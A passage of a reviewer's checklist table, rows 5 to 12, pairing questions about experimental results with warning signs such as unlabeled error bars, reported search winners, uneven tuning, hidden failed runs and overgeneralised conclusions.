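| 5 | What does each "±" describe? | Error bars have no label, or a standard deviation is impossible for the stated number of seeds. |
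| 6 | How did they pick the value, and did they measure it again with fresh seeds? | The winning result in the search is also the headline result. |
| 7 | Does the interval for cost, and not just the mean, lie below the limit? | A tick or a cross depends on a gap smaller than the margin of error. |
| 8 | Did they compare values using the interval of the difference and a smallest difference that matters? | The highest mean is in bold, or "no significant difference" becomes "the same". |
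| 9 | Did they allow for the number of comparisons? | The text highlights one success from a table with dozens of entries. |
| 10 | Did every method get a similar amount of tuning? | The new method has a grid search and its rivals have default settings. |
| 11 | Can readers see the result of every run? | Only smoothed averages are available, and nobody mentions failed runs. |
| 12 | Do the conclusions stay within the tasks, limits and training procedure tested? | The experimenters recommend one value for every task, or call a setting robust after testing it on one. |
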